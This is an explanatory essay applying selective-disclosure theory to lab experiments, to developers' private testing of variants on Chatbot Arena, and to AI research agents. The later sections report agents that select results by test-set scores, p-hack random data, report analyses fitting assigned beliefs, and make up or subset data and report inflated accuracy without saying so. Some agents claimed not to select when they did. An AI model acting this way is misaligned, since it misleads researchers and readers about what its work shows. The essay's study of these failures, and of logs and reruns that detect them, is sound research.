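A prosecutor who runs several tests in secret can pick out the most favorable result. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of selection with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and each of its balls is marked with a letter from A to D. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls are As and 10 percent are Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares are reversed. One student, the sender, sees the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and may show a limited number of those balls to another student, the receiver. The receiver then states the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the urn is red. The sender earns one point for each percentage point, and the receiver earns more on average for an accurate answer.

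The sender and receiver both know how many balls the sender has drawn. In Arieli and Stewart's model the receiver doesn't know this number, but Farina and colleagues fixed the number so that they could separate reasoning errors from wrong beliefs about how much evidence the sender had.

The table again reports information as a correlation, this time with the urn's color. The "sent" figures assume a receiver who responds as well as possible to senders' actual behavior, and the "received" figures use receivers' real answers.

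| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Share of that limit used | Information predicted | Information sent | Information received | Receivers' average overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
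| 50 | 3 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Senders often hid bad balls when they could show every ball they had drawn. When they had drawn more than they could show, they almost always showed as many as allowed and chose the best. In the last 15 rounds, 56 percent of senders exactly matched the theory's prediction at least four times out of five.

The theory predicts that three balls chosen from 10 draws give more information than three balls from only 3 draws. A red urn will nearly always yield three good letters in 10 draws, so a sender who can't show them probably has a yellow urn. With 50 draws, almost any sender can show three As, so the evidence means little.

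Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the sender draws only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82 percent, and receivers answered 82 percent. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they answered 64 percent. If every sender showed the best ball, the right answer would be about 50 percent, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 percent of the time. This supports the assumption that the judge discounts a flag when the prosecutor may have had several tries, but weakens the assumption that she discounts it by the right amount.

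The senders gained from this too. They earned one point for each percentage point of the receiver's answer, so the overestimates in the last column equal their gain from facing these receivers instead of perfectly rational ones. Rational answers would average about 50, the prior, under any disclosure policy, so the commitment payoff is also 50 points. Senders earned 5 to 12 points more than that.

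In the courtroom, taking a flag at face value does more harm than trusting silence. If the judge does this when the prosecutor has secretly run the usual test twice, the prosecutor wins 77 percent of cases and the judge gets only 53 percent of verdicts right, fewer than if she acquitted everyone.

Receivers made errors of similar size about hidden evidence and selected evidence. Farina and colleagues show that these errors could both arise if a fixed share of receivers took whatever they saw at face value and inferred nothing from what was missing. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common.

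Other senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, held back so as not to mislead the receiver. When the urn was yellow, they avoided showing high letters and often showed their worst letters instead. They made up 17 percent of senders when the sender could show 3 balls out of 50, and earned 51 points on average, compared with 65 for senders who followed the theory. They are the main reason that senders with many balls gave away more than predicted. None of the theorems allows for this reluctance to deceive, which hurts the sender and helps the receiver.

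A rule that made senders show as many balls as the limit allowed would do little, especially when they had more balls than they could show, because they already used nearly the whole limit. For a single ball, Farina and colleagues simulated the rule and found that the information received would stay at 0.32 or rise to 0.34, depending on whether receivers also became better at interpreting what they saw. Raising the limit from one ball to three helped much more than this rule would when the sender had 10 balls, but not when the sender had 50. None of these results test a duty to show every ball, which would remove selection.

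### When the sender also chooses the test

A search found no experiments in which the sender publicly chooses a test, privately sees the result and then decides whether to disclose it. No one seems to have directly tested the equivalence between commitment and voluntary disclosure. Farina and colleagues write that experimental work on selective disclosure is "in its early stages," and in their own design the sender can't choose how many balls to draw.

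Several experiments come close to testing this. In Fréchette and colleagues' treatment with full commitment and unverifiable messages, the sender in effect designs a test, but the computer reports its result. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Nguyen that gave senders a short menu of ready-made plans. A large fraction chose the best plan given how receivers behaved, which suggests that a simpler choice might reduce commitment blindness. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) studies the strategic choice of a research sample. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), the sender reported two facts, only one of which could be checked, and outcomes differed depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose which one. But the sender already knew both facts, so the choice was about what to prove, not what to investigate.

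A direct test would compare two groups of senders who choose tests in public, one with a duty to report and one without. The adviser's problem, with its small and large investments, would reveal an effect of the duty that an urn with one red ball and two blue ones could miss. With the urn, a skeptical receiver and one who infers nothing from silence would both guess blue, so the experiment could show no effect even if receivers misread silence badly.

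## AI developers and AI research agents that choose their own tests

Companies that build AI models choose many of the tests that others use to judge those models, and they often see the results first. AI research agents also choose which analyses to run and which result to report. Studies of both describe what happens but don't use the disclosure theorems, so any match with the theory is an inference. That match depends on whether readers can see the choice of test, know how many tests were run, check the results and allow for selection.

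### Many private variants and one published score

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can test unreleased models there under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and withdraw any model they choose.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site from January to March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their developers. They found 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. The conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and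 it ranked second.

Readers know how the test works, and a developer can't invent a score because the site's operator calculates it. But readers don't know how many variants the developer tried. This resembles the prosecutor who secretly runs several tests and shows the judge the best result, except that the developer can't make the test stricter to offset the extra tries. The variants are also different models, whereas the prosecutor keeps testing the same defendant. If one variant really is better, users gain when the developer releases it, but its score misleads them to the extent that it reflects luck in the votes.

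### How much of the gain is luck

When scores contain random error, the best of several scores is higher on average than a single one. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

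Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made the model and competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose to publish only the higher score can exploit that noise.

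The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the excess would be about 13 points, roughly in line with Arena's estimate.

In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality. This supports Arena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best models.

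A developer can also build a variant specifically to do well on the test. In April 2025, the operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The operator then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. The original score was genuine, but it came from a different model than the one people could download, and a verifiable result is of little use to readers who are mistaken about which model was tested.

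### What the operator has changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including private variants' scores, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

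By September 2025, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, had dropped the threshold of 10 from its policy and now marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until there were "enough" fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) lets developers preview a model on the site shortly before its official release if they confirm in writing that the previewed and released models are identical. A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also says that once the test of a public model begins, the company can't stop it and will publish the score.

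All three versions still allow developers to test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw. None requires anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried.

The fresh votes work like a second test that the developer can't hide. If the final score used only these votes, luck in the private round would no longer matter. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point error built up over 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more. Readers could allow for this if they knew the number of variants, but from a preliminary label they can learn only that some private testing took place. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers discount these scores, but in the laboratory experiments people discounted selected evidence too little.

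The two sides also disagree about who could test in private. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew they could test many variants. Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and every developer has the same rights. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy could have been clearer.

### Research software that selects on the final test

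Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, then check the chosen method once on separate test data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two open-source automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this. Each system designs and runs several experiments, uses an internal scoring rule to choose which to pursue or report, and writes papers.

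The researchers took 20 projects from each system and picked five candidate experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate on the training and validation data had the best test score. If a system ignored test scores, this would make no difference to its choices. In 200 trials per condition, the systems chose as follows:

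| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

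Both systems therefore tend to select results that look good on the test data. As in the models with hidden capacity, a reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell how many candidates the system tried. But unlike the senders in those models, these systems have a fixed scoring rule that doesn't respond to readers, so nothing makes them compensate for the extra tries.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems reported only favorable measures of performance, but they did find inaccurate reporting, which the theorems rule out by assumption. In 5 of 20 runs in another experiment, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it had been given, or made up its own. Four of those runs reported accuracy of 97 percent or more, although deliberate errors in the original data should have limited accuracy to about 70 or 80 percent. The papers sometimes didn't mention the change, and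 in those cases even a reader who knew the number of runs couldn't interpret the result correctly.

The AI Scientist v2 also favored easy tests when it could see the best previous score on each. With the scores visible, it chose from the easiest of five groups 47 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when it couldn't see them. These results come from two systems running on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may behave differently.

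### Agents that find effects in random data

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested newer models on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. They asked four AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding." A statistical test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5 percent of the time. The agents reported one between 54 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. A researcher who ran independent tests and reported the best result would need about 15 tests to reach the lower rate and about 76 to reach the higher one.

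The request for a compelling finding probably matters, and agents don't always select this way. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, one model was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while another chose the same analysis every time. Some agents selected strongly but claimed they hadn't. Some also tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which ones to consider.

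An agent may also select results that match an opinion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The agents tended to report results that fit their beliefs, even on immigration data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any real relationship.

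The reports were hard to fault individually. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 percent of 160 reports, and a majority of each three-person expert panel agreed with it on 31 of 40 sampled reports. The reviewers could check the analysis in each report but couldn't see the other 99 analyses. Each report is therefore like a flag with a genuine certificate from a prosecutor who may have run many tests.

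Other evidence suggests that this kind of steering has limits. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a hypothesis. Across 20 runs per group, the estimates barely moved, but one agent's written verdict on the hypothesis changed. Readers would have to check the estimates to avoid being misled by the verdict. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that the latest models seem to resist being steered by beliefs assigned to them.

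There is less evidence from everyday use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of its product. In some sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavorable results, but the paper doesn't report how often.

### Cheap reruns and records of them

In the study by Miao and colleagues, a run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than two cents per analysis. A high enough fee could stop the prosecutor from rerunning a test, but a fee of two cents deters almost nobody. Readers should therefore ask for much stronger evidence, or for a way to see all the analyses that were run.

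Software can make the search visible by recording every step. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw in automated research. Its accuracy was 51 percent when it saw only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74 percent when it also saw the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects. For selection of favorable results, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 70 percent. The researchers had planted some of the other flaws themselves, so the overall rates may differ for flaws that occur naturally.

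Miao and colleagues use logs to compare a reported result with the other analyses that agents tried on the same data. For the immigration question, their agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, for about $100. The results ranged from strongly negative to positive, and 71 percent were negative. Readers can use this distribution to see whether a published result is typical or extreme. But the comparison depends on which beliefs the researchers give the agents, and an extreme result isn't necessarily wrong.

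Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent to find out how strongly it selects. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the agent's chosen analysis and its p-value, p, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.
2. Run the same analysis on many random subsets of the data, and separate the subsets where the p-value is no higher than p from the rest.
3. Restart the agent on some subsets from each group, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ for the favorable subsets and a₀ for the others.
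4. Calculate the corrected p-value:

p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for the judge. Suppose p is 0.03 and the agent chose the analysis again on 60 percent of favorable subsets but only 25 percent of the others. The corrected p-value is about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

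In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5 percent. A reader who uses it doesn't need to know how many analyses the agent tried, whereas the judge in the theory has to work out how the prosecutor selects his evidence. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and selects in a similar way on smaller samples. It also works poorly if the request is so open-ended that the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice.

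Neither logs nor reruns show everything a person does with an agent. Someone could run it ten times and submit the log of only the best run. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues likewise doesn't cover a researcher who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results. Someone other than the sender has to record every run for the number of runs to be known. Arena can do this because every private variant runs on its site.

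Another approach is to make advance testing impossible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect research that uses language models to generate or label data. It proposes that researchers register an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. They can't have tried the analysis on that model in private, so they choose the analysis without knowing its result, as the prosecutor does in the basic theorem.

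### Language models in persuasion games

A few studies have put language models into persuasion games. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models played both sender and receiver, and stronger models gained more from persuasion. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings where the theoretical answer was known. Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in further experiments.

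A search found no study in which a language model chooses a test, sees the result and decides whether to disclose it. The evidence shows that research agents can select favorable results, but it does not show whether they would choose a less informative test because it is more persuasive, or how a model receiving the findings would interpret silence.
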